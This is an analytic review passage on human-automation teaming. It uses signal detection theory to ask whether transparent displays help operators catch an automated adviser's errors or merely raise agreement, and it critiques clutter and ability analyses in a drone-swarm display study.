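Selection makes sense when ability strongly affects performance with the display that operators will use (that is, when b2 + b3 is large). It is therefore more valuable if the display enhances the effect of ability, and pointless if the display equalises performance. Wright and colleagues note that Lathan and Tracey in 2002 proposed selecting robot operators for spatial ability, after finding that people with more of it steered a robot through a maze faster and with fewer errors. But a correlation of 0.34, the average in Höffler's analysis, accounts for only about 12% of the variance in performance. The choice of test also matters, since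 the cube test would not have helped predict who found threats in the convoy study. Selecting for gaming experience would be even easier, but it would reject capable people who don't play.

Training is more appealing if operators can learn the abilities they lack. *The malleability of spatial skills*, a meta-analysis of training studies, reports that spatial training also improved performance on unpractised spatial tasks. But doing better on spatial tests does not guarantee better supervision, and training on the display itself may be more direct. In the 2013 convoy study, people with good spatial orientation had high awareness scores, yet only the frequent action gamers actively watched the drone's camera feed at every level of autonomy. Wright and colleagues conclude that operators need practice to learn how to use that feed. However, looking at it more did not predict higher awareness,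 so training would have to teach people what to look for.

An adaptive display is worthwhile only if some people do better with less information. In the equation, transparency has no benefit when ability equals −b1/b3. For the invented display that compensates, this point is two standard deviations above average. If ability follows a bell curve, only about 2% of operators would do better with the plain display, so it would be simpler to give everyone the transparent one. With a b3 of −15, about a quarter would do better with the plain display, so there would be a much stronger reason to use an adaptive one.

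Kalyuga recommends reducing guidance as learners gain knowledge, and notes that this requires quick tests during learning. Wright and colleagues similarly argue that automation should adapt to both the operator's skill and the difficulty of the task. A display could hide explanations that an operator no longer needs, but it would have to distinguish what the operator has already learned from evidence that has just changed. Letting operators open and close the explanations themselves would make the tests unnecessary, but people who trust the agent too much may be the least likely to open them.

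## Do operators catch more agent errors or simply agree more?

As in the convoy example, an operator who accepts every recommendation from a mostly reliable agent can score well without catching any errors. A more transparent display might therefore raise overall accuracy either because people judge the advice better or because they question it less, and the accuracy figure could be much the same in both cases.

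In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people looked for targets with the help of automation. They were right 81% of the time with an aid that raised few false alarms and 82% with one that raised many, but their own readiness to report a target differed significantly between the two.

### Separating judgement from willingness to agree

Signal detection theory assumes that each recommendation gives the operator an impression of how good it is. Good recommendations tend to make better impressions than bad ones, but the two sets of impressions overlap. The operator accepts a recommendation when the impression is above some cut-off.

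Two numbers then describe the operator. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions that good and bad recommendations make, in standard deviations. It measures how well the operator tells them apart. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off. At zero the operator leans neither way, and a negative c means a readiness to agree. The formulas are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

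c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where H is the hit rate and F is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator accepts. The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.842 and 40% becomes −0.253.

Suppose an agent makes 100 recommendations, of which 75 are right and 25 are wrong. With a plain display, an operator accepts 80% of the right ones and rejects 60% of the wrong ones. F, the share of wrong recommendations accepted, is therefore 40%, and d′ is 0.842 + 0.253, or about 1.10. The table compares these results with three ways a transparent display might change them.

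| Display | Hits | Correct rejections | Accuracy | d′ | c | Wrong recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 60% | 75.0% | 1.10 | −0.29 | 10 |
| Transparent, operator only agrees more | 90% | 43% | 78.1% | 1.10 | −0.73 | 14 |
| Transparent, operator only judges better | 86% | 68% | 81.2% | 1.53 | −0.29 | 8 |
| Transparent, operator does both | 90% | 60% | 82.5% | 1.53 | −0.51 | 10 |

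An operator who only agrees more judges advice no better and accepts four more wrong recommendations, yet accuracy rises by three percentage points. The operator in the last row has the highest accuracy but accepts 10 wrong recommendations, as many as with the plain display. Better judgement alone would have cut that number to eight, but agreeing more often brought it back to 10.

If the rate of correct rejections stays flat when the display gives operators more information, they have not become better at catching the agent's mistakes. They may still have learned something from the display, because correct rejections would have fallen if they had simply become more inclined to agree.

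### Two hundred missions with a fallible adviser

The results of a real experiment resembled the last row. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 undergraduates each completed 200 missions. In each mission, they had up to 25 seconds to choose between two uncrewed vehicles. A map showed each vehicle's travel time, its fuel use and how easily others could discover it, and the importance of these three factors varied between missions. Rain and other conditions along a route could change the figures.

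A decision aid called the Recommender proposed one of the vehicles. It was wrong on a quarter of the missions because it left out a condition on the route or miscalculated its effect. After each mission, participants learned whether they and the Recommender had been right.

Each participant completed 100 missions with each of two displays. The less transparent display showed only how heavily the Recommender weighted each quality. The other also showed which vehicle it rated better on each quality, with bar graphs of its scores, a symbol for every condition it had taken into account, and the amount it had added or subtracted. Participants could catch an error by comparing the graph with the map. If there was rain on the route but no rain symbol above the bar, the Recommender had not accounted for it. The researchers also put harmless errors into 10% of the missions with correct advice, so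 that participants could not simply reject the advice whenever they found an error.

| Measure | Less transparent | More transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 86% | 91% |
| Correct rejections | 72% | 73% |
| d′ | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| c | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload (self-rated, 1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one in correct rejections. Per 100 missions, the average participant accepted about four more good recommendations with the more transparent display, and still accepted about seven bad ones. The rise in d′ indicates that participants judged the advice better. If c had stayed at −0.25, this improvement should have raised correct rejections by about five percentage points.

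Before they used the Recommender, participants completed 20 practice missions on their own and chose the right vehicle about 83% of the time. The hit and rejection rates imply that their accuracy with advice was about 82% or 83% on the less transparent display and about 86% or 87% on the more transparent one. Participants had the least experience during practice, so the comparison should favour the advice. Even so, advice without much explanation seems to have saved them a couple of seconds and otherwise added little.

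### Telling operators how confident the agent is

About half of the participants also saw a label describing the Recommender as "somewhat" or "highly" confident, which they had been told meant 60% and 90%. The researchers expected lower confidence to prompt people to check the advice using the graphs, which would make the transparent display more useful.

Adding the labels had no overall effect on accuracy, time, workload or trust, but participants did respond to them. When the label changed from "somewhat" to "highly" confident, hits rose from 87% to 91% and correct rejections fell from 74% to 64%. The criterion moved from −0.23 to −0.53 while d′ hardly changed, so the "highly" label made people more willing to agree but no better at telling good advice from bad. The more transparent display did not prevent this. With its graphs in view, participants still refused 75% of the wrong recommendations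 marked "somewhat" confident but only 67% of those marked "highly" confident.

An earlier experiment had a better result. McGuirl and Sarter reported in 2006 that showing pilots an icing aid's confidence made them less likely to follow its wrong advice. But the aid was right only 25% of the time when its confidence was low, so a pilot who always did the opposite of its low-confidence advice would have done well. In the 2024 experiment, the Recommender was still right 60% of the time when it was "somewhat" confident, so refusing all such advice would have done more harm than good.

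The result also differs from that of Mercado and colleagues, whose notes about specific uncertainties, such as the effect of fog, raised correct rejections without reducing hits. A general confidence label shows only how likely the agent is to be right. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to show that the type of information caused the different results, but the contrast is a reason not to treat all information about uncertainty as equivalent.

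### How much agreement is too much?

Although "agreement bias" sounds like a fault, leaning towards agreement is sensible when most advice is good. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, the criterion that minimises the total cost of mistakes is

best c = ln(K × W / R) / d′

where W is the share of recommendations that are wrong, R is the share that are right, and K is how many times worse it is to accept a wrong recommendation than to refuse a right one.

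In the 2024 experiment, W/R was one third. If both mistakes are equally bad, K is 1, and the best criterion for someone with a d′ of 2.15 is about −0.51. The average criterion with the more transparent display was −0.39, so participants agreed slightly less often than would have maximised accuracy. With the less transparent display, the best criterion was about −0.61 and the average was −0.25. By this standard, participants were too reluctant to accept advice with the less transparent display, and the shift towards agreement was an improvement.

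The conclusion reverses if wrongly accepting a recommendation is more serious than wrongly rejecting one. When K is 3, the best criterion is zero, so participants agreed too readily with both displays, and more so with the transparent one. Sending the slower of two vehicles on a patrol might be little worse than refusing the faster one, but accepting the wrong target for a weapon would be far worse than refusing the right one. An experiment that treats the two errors as equally serious may therefore lead designers to choose a display that is unsuitable for tasks like choosing weapon targets.

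Operators may check an agent's advice more when the stakes are higher, though the evidence is mixed. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found that operators checked the advice more often, and rejected more of the wrong advice, when mistakes carried larger penalties. Transparency made them check less often and did not improve their accuracy. A later experiment also took more from participants' bonuses for mistakes on high-risk missions, but found that the stakes had no effect on accuracy.

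### Reliability and time pressure

Researchers at the University of Western Australia ran most of the other experiments with this vehicle task, and hits account for most of the gains in those as well. In a 2023 experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues gave participants a second task without automated help. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (2024), Tatasciore and Loft allowed 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. Transparency raised d′ in both experiments, but operators also became more inclined to agree, and they improved more at accepting good advice than at refusing bad advice.

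Having only 12 seconds made people less accurate and increased their workload. A more transparent display still helped, but it did not offset the harm. At least in this task, this partly answers the question Bhaskara raised in 2017 about whether transparency works under time pressure.

The agent's reliability made a bigger difference to the pattern. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, 193 people used a Recommender that was either 65% or 90% reliable. One display showed the Recommender's final scores for each vehicle, and a more transparent one also showed how it had calculated them. The instructions described its reliability only roughly, but participants received feedback after each of 120 missions.

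With the less transparent display, people using the 65% reliable Recommender had a lower hit rate than those using the 90% reliable one. With the more transparent display, this gap disappeared. The researchers conclude that transparency stopped people from rejecting good advice just because the agent had often been wrong before.

The conclusion is reasonable, but the hit measure makes it slightly less clear. To score a hit, participants had to choose the recommended vehicle and correctly say whether the information behind the advice was accurate. Someone who accepted a good recommendation but missed a harmless error in the calculation did not score a hit. Part of the gap could therefore reflect trouble spotting errors, which the more transparent display made easier to see.

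Transparency did not raise correct rejections at either level of reliability. Among people with the more transparent display, those using the less reliable Recommender rejected 76% of its wrong recommendations, and those using the more reliable one rejected 65%. This comparison is somewhat uncertain because the more reliable Recommender made at most 12 wrong recommendations in the whole experiment, and the overall test found no significant interaction. Still, the direction makes sense, because a person who has seen dozens of good recommendations in a row has less reason to compare the next graph with the map.

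### Can operators find the errors when they look?

The errors in these displays do not seem especially hard to find. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) asked participants after each mission whether the displayed information had been accurate. Participants answered correctly 93% of the time when the system also recommended a vehicle and 94% when it did not. About two-thirds of the displays were accurate, so participants must have recognised nearly four in five of the faulty ones, and probably more. However, they had up to a minute for each mission and knew the question was coming.

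The same experiment separated the effect of the information from the effect of the recommendations. Each of the 142 students completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. One group saw no additional information, another saw the system's final scores, and a third also saw how the system had calculated them. Recommendations raised accuracy from 85% to 89%, although 17.5% of them were wrong. The additional information significantly improved accuracy only when participants also received a recommendation.

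Gegoff and colleagues had predicted the opposite, expecting people to study the information more closely if they had to decide for themselves. They interpret the one-percentage-point improvement in spotting faulty displays as a sign that this happened. That difference is statistically significant, but it is a weak reason to remove recommendations from a display. The evidence that information helps only alongside a recommendation is not strong either, because the benefit of information did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

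In two experiments reported in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), letting people request a more transparent display did not improve their decisions compared with always having either that display or the less transparent one. The option might be expected to help if operators can find errors but often don't look, since someone who asks for an explanation presumably intends to read it. The experiments had 73 and 88 student participants and used advice that was 80% reliable. In the first, participants asked for the more transparent display on 39% of missions and tended to ask when a mission looked difficult. In the second, they asked for it on 43% of missions, with 24% of participants never asking and 14% always asking.

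The first of these experiments is also the clearest case of people simply agreeing more. When the researchers fixed the display, hits rose from 88% with the less transparent version to 92% with the more transparent one, and c moved from −0.30 to −0.48. d′ did not change significantly, and the average rate of correct rejections was highest with the less transparent display. The two displays alternated unpredictably within a block of missions, which may have kept participants from developing a routine for checking the graphs. In the second experiment, each display had its own block. The overall difference in d′ was not quite significant (p = 0.07), but among participants who reached a fixed display in their last block, those with the more transparent one had a higher d′. People may need practice before an explanation helps them judge advice.

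*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) reports an experiment in which, whenever participants' trust in the agent seemed inappropriate, a message told them to take their time and check the display carefully. The message did not make their use of the advice more accurate, with or without the more transparent display, although transparency itself helped.

The cause of these null results is unclear. Participants may have ignored the graphs, looked at them without comparing them with the map, or found an error and wrongly decided it was harmless. Eye tracking could show whether they ignored the graphs. Researchers could also cover the graphs until participants clicked on them, then ask what error they had found.

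### What the combined evidence can separate

Tatasciore and colleagues also combined the two experiments with four earlier ones from their group. On average, more transparency raised hits and d′, made correct decisions faster, reduced workload and increased trust. It also made people more inclined to agree with the advice, but did not significantly change correct rejections. For this task, then, operators judged the advice more accurately and agreed with it more, so they caught about as many errors as they did with less transparency.

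The analysis covers one laboratory's work on one task. All four of the earlier experiments in the pool found that transparency raised d′, so the pool must exclude the 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, which found that transparency lowered d′ and correct rejections. The average across all vehicle tasks might therefore be less favourable.

Broader reviews cover more tasks but address this question less. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, a 2020 review by Bhaskara and colleagues compared two models of transparency using five experiments. It found emerging evidence that transparency improved people's use of automation, possible evidence of better awareness, and a possible increase in workload, which one study measured by pupil size. More transparency did not consistently improve performance.

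Van de Merwe and colleagues searched for studies in safety-critical fields published up to January 2021. They found 1,575 articles, read 59 in full and kept 17, about half of them military. They recorded whether each measure improved, worsened or stayed the same. Awareness and performance tended to improve, without extra workload, when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised what it did. Counting results treats a small improvement the same as a large one. The studies also differed in task, type of agent and how well the display integrated the new information, so it is unclear from the count which of these differences caused the results to vary.

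A meta-analysis, which combines the sizes of effects, avoids the first problem. Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, found a large benefit to accuracy and a medium benefit to speed, according to the summary in *Transparent systems, opaque results*. Situation awareness and dependence on the automation also rose. The Western Australian experiments likewise found that accuracy and dependence rose, but both would also rise if people merely agreed more with an agent that was usually right.

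Sargent and colleagues also counted several kinds of information as transparency, including raw data, confidence ratings and explanations of the algorithm. In the 2024 vehicle experiment, bar graphs improved people's judgement, while confidence labels only changed how willing they were to agree, so an average across both kinds of display might not describe the effect of either.

In a less favourable meta-analysis, done for a 2023 thesis at the University of Toronto, Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Transparency may still have an effect, since benefits in some tasks and harm in others could produce the same result. To resolve the disagreement, researchers would need to report hits and correct rejections separately, along with how many recommendations were right and wrong. A later analysis could then calculate d′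 and c for each study, and compare displays that add reasons with those that add only a confidence rating.

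## Does clutter explain the results?

Measurements by Roundtree and colleagues suggest that reduced clutter does not explain the summary display's success, even though the display removes 800 moving icons that could make everything else on the map harder to find. While people were answering SA probes, clutter averaged 31.4% with the summary display and 30.1% with the individual-agents display, yet people using the summary display answered far more of the questions correctly.

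The percentages measure only how much of each screen was full, not how hard it was to read, so they are not good evidence against the clutter explanation.

### Area, crowding and search

Roundtree and colleagues follow a human factors textbook in defining clutter as the percentage of the display's area that objects occupy. By this measure, the 800 drones, at 64 pixels each, add as much clutter as one blank square about 226 pixels wide in a corner of the screen. An operator is unlikely to find the two equally distracting. The drones keep moving, bunch together near the hubs, and can hide labels as they pass over them. Any of these could slow the search for a particular site without changing the percentage.

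Counting items instead of pixels would not solve the problem. According to *Measuring Visual Complexity of Cluster-Based Visualizations* (2013), the number of shapes in a display is only weakly related to its visual complexity, and few tools for visualisations measured how much the shapes overlap. In *Visual clutter*, Semizer, Gopu and Weiss (2026) separated the number of items from their arrangement and from the complexity of the surface beneath them. All three contributed to clutter, but human judgements and computer metrics reflected only some of them. The surface in the drone task was a city map, which Roundtree and colleagues left out of their calculation because it was nearly identical on both displays and operators did not need it to choose a site.

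Others define clutter by its effect. Rosenholtz and colleagues, whose definition appears in *Predicting human complexity perception of real-world scenes*, call a scene cluttered when surplus items, or the way they are drawn or arranged, make people worse at some task. By that definition, a screen can show more without being more cluttered.

The same group devised feature congestion, an established way of estimating clutter from an image. It treats a screen as cluttered if a new item would be hard to notice. A red warning stands out on plain grey but much less among yellow, green and blue drones. A program therefore measures how much colour, contrast and orientation vary around each point of the image. *Can Peripheral Representations Improve Clutter Metrics on Complex Scenes?* (2016) explains that this produces a map of clutter at each point and a single score for the whole image or a chosen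 region.

Feature congestion would take account of the city map in the drone displays and show where the crowding was worst. It might also rank drones and pop-up windows differently. A window showing the support for a site covers as many pixels as 514 drones, but it is a grey box with a few numbers in it and may hide a busy stretch of map. Roundtree and colleagues did not calculate feature congestion, so it is unknown which display would have scored higher.

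The measure works on still images, so it would miss the drones' movement. *Predicting Reaction Time to Comprehend Scenes with Foveated Scene Understanding Maps* (2025) points out that it also does not account for where the viewer is looking or which information the task requires. In *Eye of the Beholder* (2025), feature congestion had almost no correlation with how complex people found a set of visualisations (r = 0.007), and only a weak one (r = 0.21) after one extreme image was removed.

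### What fills the screen

The global clutter score in the drone study is

global clutter = 100 × (fixed parts + hubs + sites + drones + pop-up windows) / 2,073,600

where each term is an area in pixels and 2,073,600 is the number of pixels on the screen. The fixed parts include the command buttons, the log and the message area.

| Item | Pixels | Share of screen |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed parts of the interface | 493,414 | 23.8% |
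| Four hubs | 9,856 | 0.5% |
| Sixteen sites, none highlighted | 27,520 | 1.3% |
| All 800 drones (individual-agents display only) | 51,200 | 2.5% |
| One site window | 32,922 | 1.6% |
| One hub window | 25,740 | 1.2% |

With all 16 sites on the map and no windows open, the individual-agents display has a clutter score of 28.1% and the summary display 25.6%. Two site windows add 65,844 pixels, more than all the drones combined, so an operator with the summary display needs only two more open windows than an operator with the individual-agents display to have the higher clutter score. The average scores while people were answering correspond to about 3.7 open site windows with the summary display and about 1.3 with the individual-agents display.

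The difference in clutter was also smaller than its statistical significance suggests. About three-quarters of each score comes from parts of the interface that never change. The median was 29% for both displays, so the summary's higher average came from some operators who opened very many windows. The highest score, 53%, is equal to about 17 site windows. The significance test treated about 670 answers as independent, although they came from 56 people.

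The lowest published score for the summary display, 27.9%, is hard to reconcile with the formula. Even with all 16 sites highlighted, which makes them slightly larger, the display would score only 26.1% with no windows open and at most 27.7% with one. Either everyone had at least two windows open around every probe, or the calculation included something that was not on the screen, perhaps the drones. The first is possible, since people with the summary relied heavily on windows. If the calculation did include the drones, subtracting them would lower the summary's average to about 28.9%, below that of the individual-agents display, and the surprising result would disappear.

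Roundtree and colleagues also calculated local clutter, which covers only the area within 500 metres of the hub or site in the question. While people answered, it averaged 35.6% with the summary display and 34.3% with the individual-agents display, which was not a significant difference. One local score reached 177%, which is possible because the researchers did not record where people had dragged the windows and assumed that no window covered anything else. They also added the percentages together for questions about several hubs or sites. On the real screen, a window could hide part of the map or sit outside the 500-metre circle.

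The researchers did not know the size of the Vanderbilt screen, so they used the Oregon State dimensions for both displays. The scale of the map is also uncertain, because they give it as about two pixels per metre but convert 500 metres to 254 pixels, which implies about two metres per pixel. The clutter scores are therefore rough estimates of what each operator saw, and a difference of 1.3 percentage points is too small to show that either display was more crowded.

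### Why fuller screens went with better answers

Within the group that used the summary display, people with more cluttered screens sometimes gave better answers. When the collectives could decide for themselves, global clutter 15 seconds before a probe correlated weakly with accuracy on perception questions (r = 0.16). In their second analysis, Roundtree and colleagues found a stronger correlation for prediction questions when the operator had to make the decision (r = 0.45), and a weak one across all questions (r = 0.20). Clutter when a question was asked or answered did not correlate significantly with accuracy, nor did clutter on the individual-agents display at any point.

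The researchers checked many combinations of question, moment, display and algorithm, so one or two of the weaker correlations could be due to chance. The correlation of 0.45 is too strong to dismiss as chance, but it does not mean that crowding helps people predict.

A more likely reason is that most of the probes depended on the windows. Opening the window for Target 3 adds 1.6 percentage points to the clutter score and also displays the answer to "What collectives are investigating Target 3?" The correlation could appear even if the extra clutter did some harm, as long as the benefit of the information was greater.

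The timing supports this explanation. Roundtree and colleagues suspect that some people learned to expect the comprehension questions and opened windows in advance. Results from the individual-agents display also suggest this. Clutter itself did not correlate with accuracy there, but when the collectives could decide for themselves, people who opened or closed more site windows in the 15 seconds before a question were more likely to answer it correctly (r = 0.37).

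Windows are a less convincing explanation for the difference between the two displays. When the operator had to make the decision, clutter while answering no longer differed significantly between them (31.7% with the summary and 31.2% with the individual-agents display). People also kept site windows open for similar shares of the decision, on average 37% with the summary and 35% with the individual-agents display. The window for the site they eventually chose was open for longer on the individual-agents display (51% of the decision, against 44%). Yet people with the summary still scored 19 percentage points higher on the probes, and neither the area covered nor the time spent with windows open accounts for a gap that large. They may have opened more useful windows, since the time a window stays open does not show whether it contained the answer to the next question.

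The icons, the confusing labels and the differences between the two groups of participants could all have contributed, as could kinds of crowding that the formula cannot measure. One result hints at crowding. With the individual-agents display, when the collectives could decide for themselves, people answered perception questions less accurately if the hub or site was far from where they had just been clicking (r = −0.18). With the summary display, accuracy did not fall with distance. Roundtree and colleagues suggest that the drones, icons and windows together may have made distant objects harder to identify. The correlation is weak, but distance from the operator's attention is a closer measure of search difficulty than a pixel count.

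Accuracy may also be the wrong measure for detecting the effects of clutter. In *Stage-Specific Effects of Spatial Organization on Visual Search Under Clutter*, people searched more slowly as clutter increased, especially when objects were placed randomly, but their accuracy stayed fairly stable. Roundtree and colleagues scored the probes for accuracy, not speed, so an operator who took ten seconds to find a site among the drones would have scored the same as one who took two.

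### Did clutter make the work harder?

If a crowded screen tires people, they might rate their workload higher. The table gives the weighted score for each part of the NASA-TLX.

| NASA-TLX score | Collective can decide: individual | Collective can decide: summary | Operator must decide: individual | Operator must decide: summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 19.3 | 23.6 | 18.3 | 16.5 |
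| Physical demand | 1.7 | 0.5 | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| Time pressure | 11.8 | 10.9 | 8.9 | 7.5 |
| Performance | 10.7 | 5.1 | 9.1 | 5.2 |
| Effort | 11.4 | 12.3 | 14.3 | 12.5 |
| Frustration | 7.4 | 4.7 | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| Overall | 62.1 | 57.1 | 60.4 | 50.6 |

Mental demand was significantly higher with the summary, but only when the collectives could decide for themselves. Roundtree and colleagues suggest that having to open windows instead of watching the drones may have increased it. But when the same people had to make the decisions, their mental demand score fell from 23.6 to 16.5, even though they kept site windows open for longer. Reading windows is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the higher score. Practice may also have helped lower the score.

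Roundtree and colleagues read the individual-agents group's higher performance score as a sign of success, but on the usual scale a higher score is worse. The published numbers fit the usual scale, because the six scores in each column add up to the overall workload score, apart from rounding. If a higher performance score meant success, feeling more successful would raise a person's overall workload score.

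When the collectives could decide for themselves, users reported less workload with the summary only because they were happier with how they had done. Overall workload was 5.1 points lower than with the individual-agents display, and the performance score, on which lower means more satisfied, was 5.6 points lower. The other five scores add up to about 52 for the summary and 51 for the individual-agents display.

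The scoring method may also have inflated the difference in mental demand. In the paired comparisons that set the weights, someone who felt successful might choose mental demand over performance as the more important source of workload. This would raise their mental demand score even if they did not rate the task as more mentally demanding. The unweighted ratings would show whether this happened, but the published tables give only the weighted scores.

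### Separating useful detail from crowding

Removing the drones from the map takes away both clutter and information, so a better experiment would vary the two separately. Everyone could have the same hub and site icons, with all the support figures in a fixed panel so nobody needed to open a window. Researchers would randomly assign people to one of three maps: one without drones, one with the real drones, and one with 800 dots that looked and moved like drones but revealed nothing about which sites had support. Participants would need to know whether the movements meant anything, because otherwise the dots might mislead them as well as distract them.

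The real drones and the meaningless dots would cover the same area. If people did worse with the dots than with the empty map, crowding or movement would be the likely cause. If they did better with the real drones than with the dots, they must have learned something useful from the drones' positions. If both happened, the two effects could cancel out, and comparing only the real drones with the empty map might show no difference. A fourth map with motionless dots would help separate the effect of movement from that of crowding.

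Eye tracking, which Roundtree and colleagues also recommend, could show at which stage any delay arose. They had to use mouse clicks in place of gaze data, but an operator can look at a site without clicking on it. The time between hearing a question and first looking at the relevant site would measure the search, and the time from then until the answer would indicate how long the operator took to understand what was there. If crowding was the problem, the dots should mainly lengthen the search. Researchers could also calculate feature congestion from screen recordings and check whether it predicted search time better than the share of pixels covered.

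## Does the benefit depend on ability in the experiments?

The summary display raised average awareness, whatever part clutter played. Roundtree and colleagues argue that it also let people of differing ability perform about equally well, which is the equalising prediction. They tested this by checking whether people who scored higher on each ability measure also answered more SA probes correctly. The table gives the correlations they reported as significant when the collectives could decide for themselves.

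| Trait | Individual-agents display | Summary display |
|---|---|---|
| Mental rotation | 0.17 overall, 0.18 perception, 0.27 comprehension | None |
| Self-rated gaming skill | None | None |
| Weekly hours on a computer | 0.12 overall, 0.21 perception | 0.21 comprehension |
| Working memory | 0.23 overall, 0.17 perception, 0.45 prediction | No test |

Mental rotation fits the prediction best, since people with higher ability gave slightly better answers on the individual-agents display, and no link with ability was reported for the summary. Gaming skill made no detectable difference on either display, so there was no difference for the summary to reduce. Working memory has the strongest correlation in the table, but only the Oregon State group took that test. Yet Roundtree and colleagues write in their second analysis that people with different working memory capacities performed about the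 same.

Computer use correlated with awareness on both displays, which is evidence against an equalising effect. But the question about computer use offered only four answers, and the top one was "more than 8" hours a week. The published averages and spreads imply that 23 of the 28 people with the individual-agents display chose the top answer. They also imply that 25 of the 28 with the summary did, so the summary's correlation depends on the three who chose a lower answer.

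Spatial ability also had no visible effect on the main task. Neither mental rotation nor gaming skill correlated with correct site choices on either display. Computer use correlated weakly with them (r = 0.16), but only on the individual-agents display.

### Are the two correlations different?

A significant correlation in one group and no significant correlation in the other does not mean that the groups differ. Suppose the correlation for mental rotation with the summary display was 0.10. Across 336 answers, the p-value would be about 0.07, and the researchers would have reported no correlation, even though 0.10 is not far from the other group's 0.17.

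The right test compares the two correlations directly. Fisher's method does this with

Z = [f(r1) − f(r2)] / √[1/(n1 − 3) + 1/(n2 − 3)]

where f(r) = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], r1 and r2 are the correlations, and n1 and n2 are the numbers of independent observations behind them. A Z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level.

The answer depends heavily on whether each person or each probe answer counts as an observation. With 28 people, a correlation of 0.17 would have a p-value of about 0.39, but the published p-value is below 0.01, which fits 336 observations (28 people times 12 probes). The analysis therefore seems to have treated each answer as independent, although each person had only one mental rotation score and people who answer one probe well tend to answer others well.

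The table gives the p-value for the difference between 0.17 and two possible correlations with the summary display, whose actual value is unpublished.

| Correlation with the summary display | Counting 336 answers per display | Counting 28 people per display |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.80 |

The difference is significant only if the unpublished correlation was close to zero and every answer counts as a separate observation.

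A test based on the number of people may understate the evidence. If the researchers correlated ability with single right or wrong answers, luck on individual questions would have weakened the correlation. Judging by how much people's scores varied, a correlation of 0.17 with single answers corresponds to about 0.43 with each person's average score. Comparing a correlation of 0.43 with one of zero, with 28 people per display, gives a p-value of about 0.10. This is stronger evidence than a p-value of 0.54, but chance is still a reasonable explanation.

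A study would need about 535 people per display to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between correlations of 0.17 and zero. If the correlation across people is really 0.43, about 80 per display would be enough. In a sample of 28 people, even a measured correlation of exactly zero under the summary display would be consistent with true values from about −0.37 to 0.37.

Roundtree and colleagues predicted that people with different abilities would not perform significantly differently with the summary. A small study can also easily appear to support this prediction, because it is more likely than a large one to miss real differences.

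The second analysis found the same pattern when the operator had to make the decision. Mental rotation correlated with awareness on the individual-agents display (r = 0.15) but not on the summary display. The pattern is therefore less likely to be a fluke of one trial, but the same 56 people took part in both, so an unusual group at either university would have affected both results. Roundtree and colleagues call their hypothesis "partially supported" in this analysis because computer use still mattered.

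### Why the summary's scores were closer together

Awareness scores varied much less with the summary display than with the individual-agents display. The standard deviation was 11 percentage points instead of 19, and the lowest score was 58% instead of 17%. This smaller spread might seem better evidence of equalising than the correlations.

Spatial ability explains little of the narrowing, though. Even a correlation of 0.43 would account for only about 18% of the variance on the individual-agents display. Completely removing the influence of spatial ability would reduce the standard deviation from 19 points to 17. Most of the narrowing must have come from something else, such as less confusion over labels or differences between the two universities.

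The probes may also have been too easy for people using the summary. At each of the three levels of awareness, at least half of these people answered every question correctly. This ceiling effect reduces the variation in scores and can hide a real effect of ability.

Easy questions do not fully explain this result. When the operator had to make the decision, scores on prediction questions averaged only 77% with the summary, and they still had no reported correlation with mental rotation. But mental rotation did not correlate with prediction scores on the individual-agents display either, so on these questions people with better mental rotation had no advantage for the summary to remove.

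### Ability in the convoy experiments

Wright and colleagues had a better design for this question because they randomly assigned people to RoboLeader's messages and tested directly whether the messages' effect differed between people with high and low scores on each trait. They measured spatial visualisation, spatial orientation, attentional control, working memory and complacency potential, a questionnaire measure of how likely a person is to over-rely on automation.

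The two experiments included about 40 tests of moderation, and none was significant. Chance alone would produce about two significant results on average at the 5% level. Ability affected performance in several tests, but those results concern whether able people did better on average, not whether they gained more from an explanation.

The next table shows the main comparisons between high and low scorers. Each figure is the gap between their averages, in standard deviations. A positive gap favours people with more of the ability or, in the last row, less complacency potential. The brackets give the number of people in the favoured group, then in the other.

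| Trait and measure | No reason | Reason | Reason and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exp. 1: spatial visualisation, route score | Similar (12, 8) | 1.59 (13, 7) | Similar (10, 10) |
| Exp. 1: spatial visualisation, perception | 0.81 (12, 8) | 1.09 (13, 7) | 1.25 (10, 10) |
| Exp. 2: spatial orientation, route score | 0.61 (12, 8) | 0.50 (8, 12) | 0.56 (10, 10) |
| Exp. 2: spatial orientation, comprehension | Similar (12, 8) | 1.29 (8, 12) | 1.42 (10, 10) |
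| Exp. 2: attentional control, route score | 0.53 (10, 10) | 0.34 (13, 7) | 0.69 (8, 12) |
| Exp. 2: working memory, comprehension | 1.01 (11, 9) | 1.02 (11, 9) | 0.44 (9, 11) |
| Exp. 2: complacency potential, correct rejections | Similar (12, 8) | 1.37 (5, 15) | 1.20 (11, 9) |

The top row looks like enhancement. When RoboLeader gave only a reason, people who did well on the cube test chose better routes than those who did not. Wright and colleagues conclude that the stronger group benefited more from the explanation, and that adding the time of the report then removed its advantage.

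This conclusion has the same flaw as the comparison of the drone displays. The gap between the stronger and weaker groups was significant with one type of message and not with the others, but the direct test found no significant difference between the gaps. Only seven people with low scores saw the message that gave only the reason, so one or two poor performances could have produced much of the effect. Wright and colleagues also describe the stronger group's overall advantage as significant at p = 0.043, although they had set a stricter threshold of 0.01 for this analysis.

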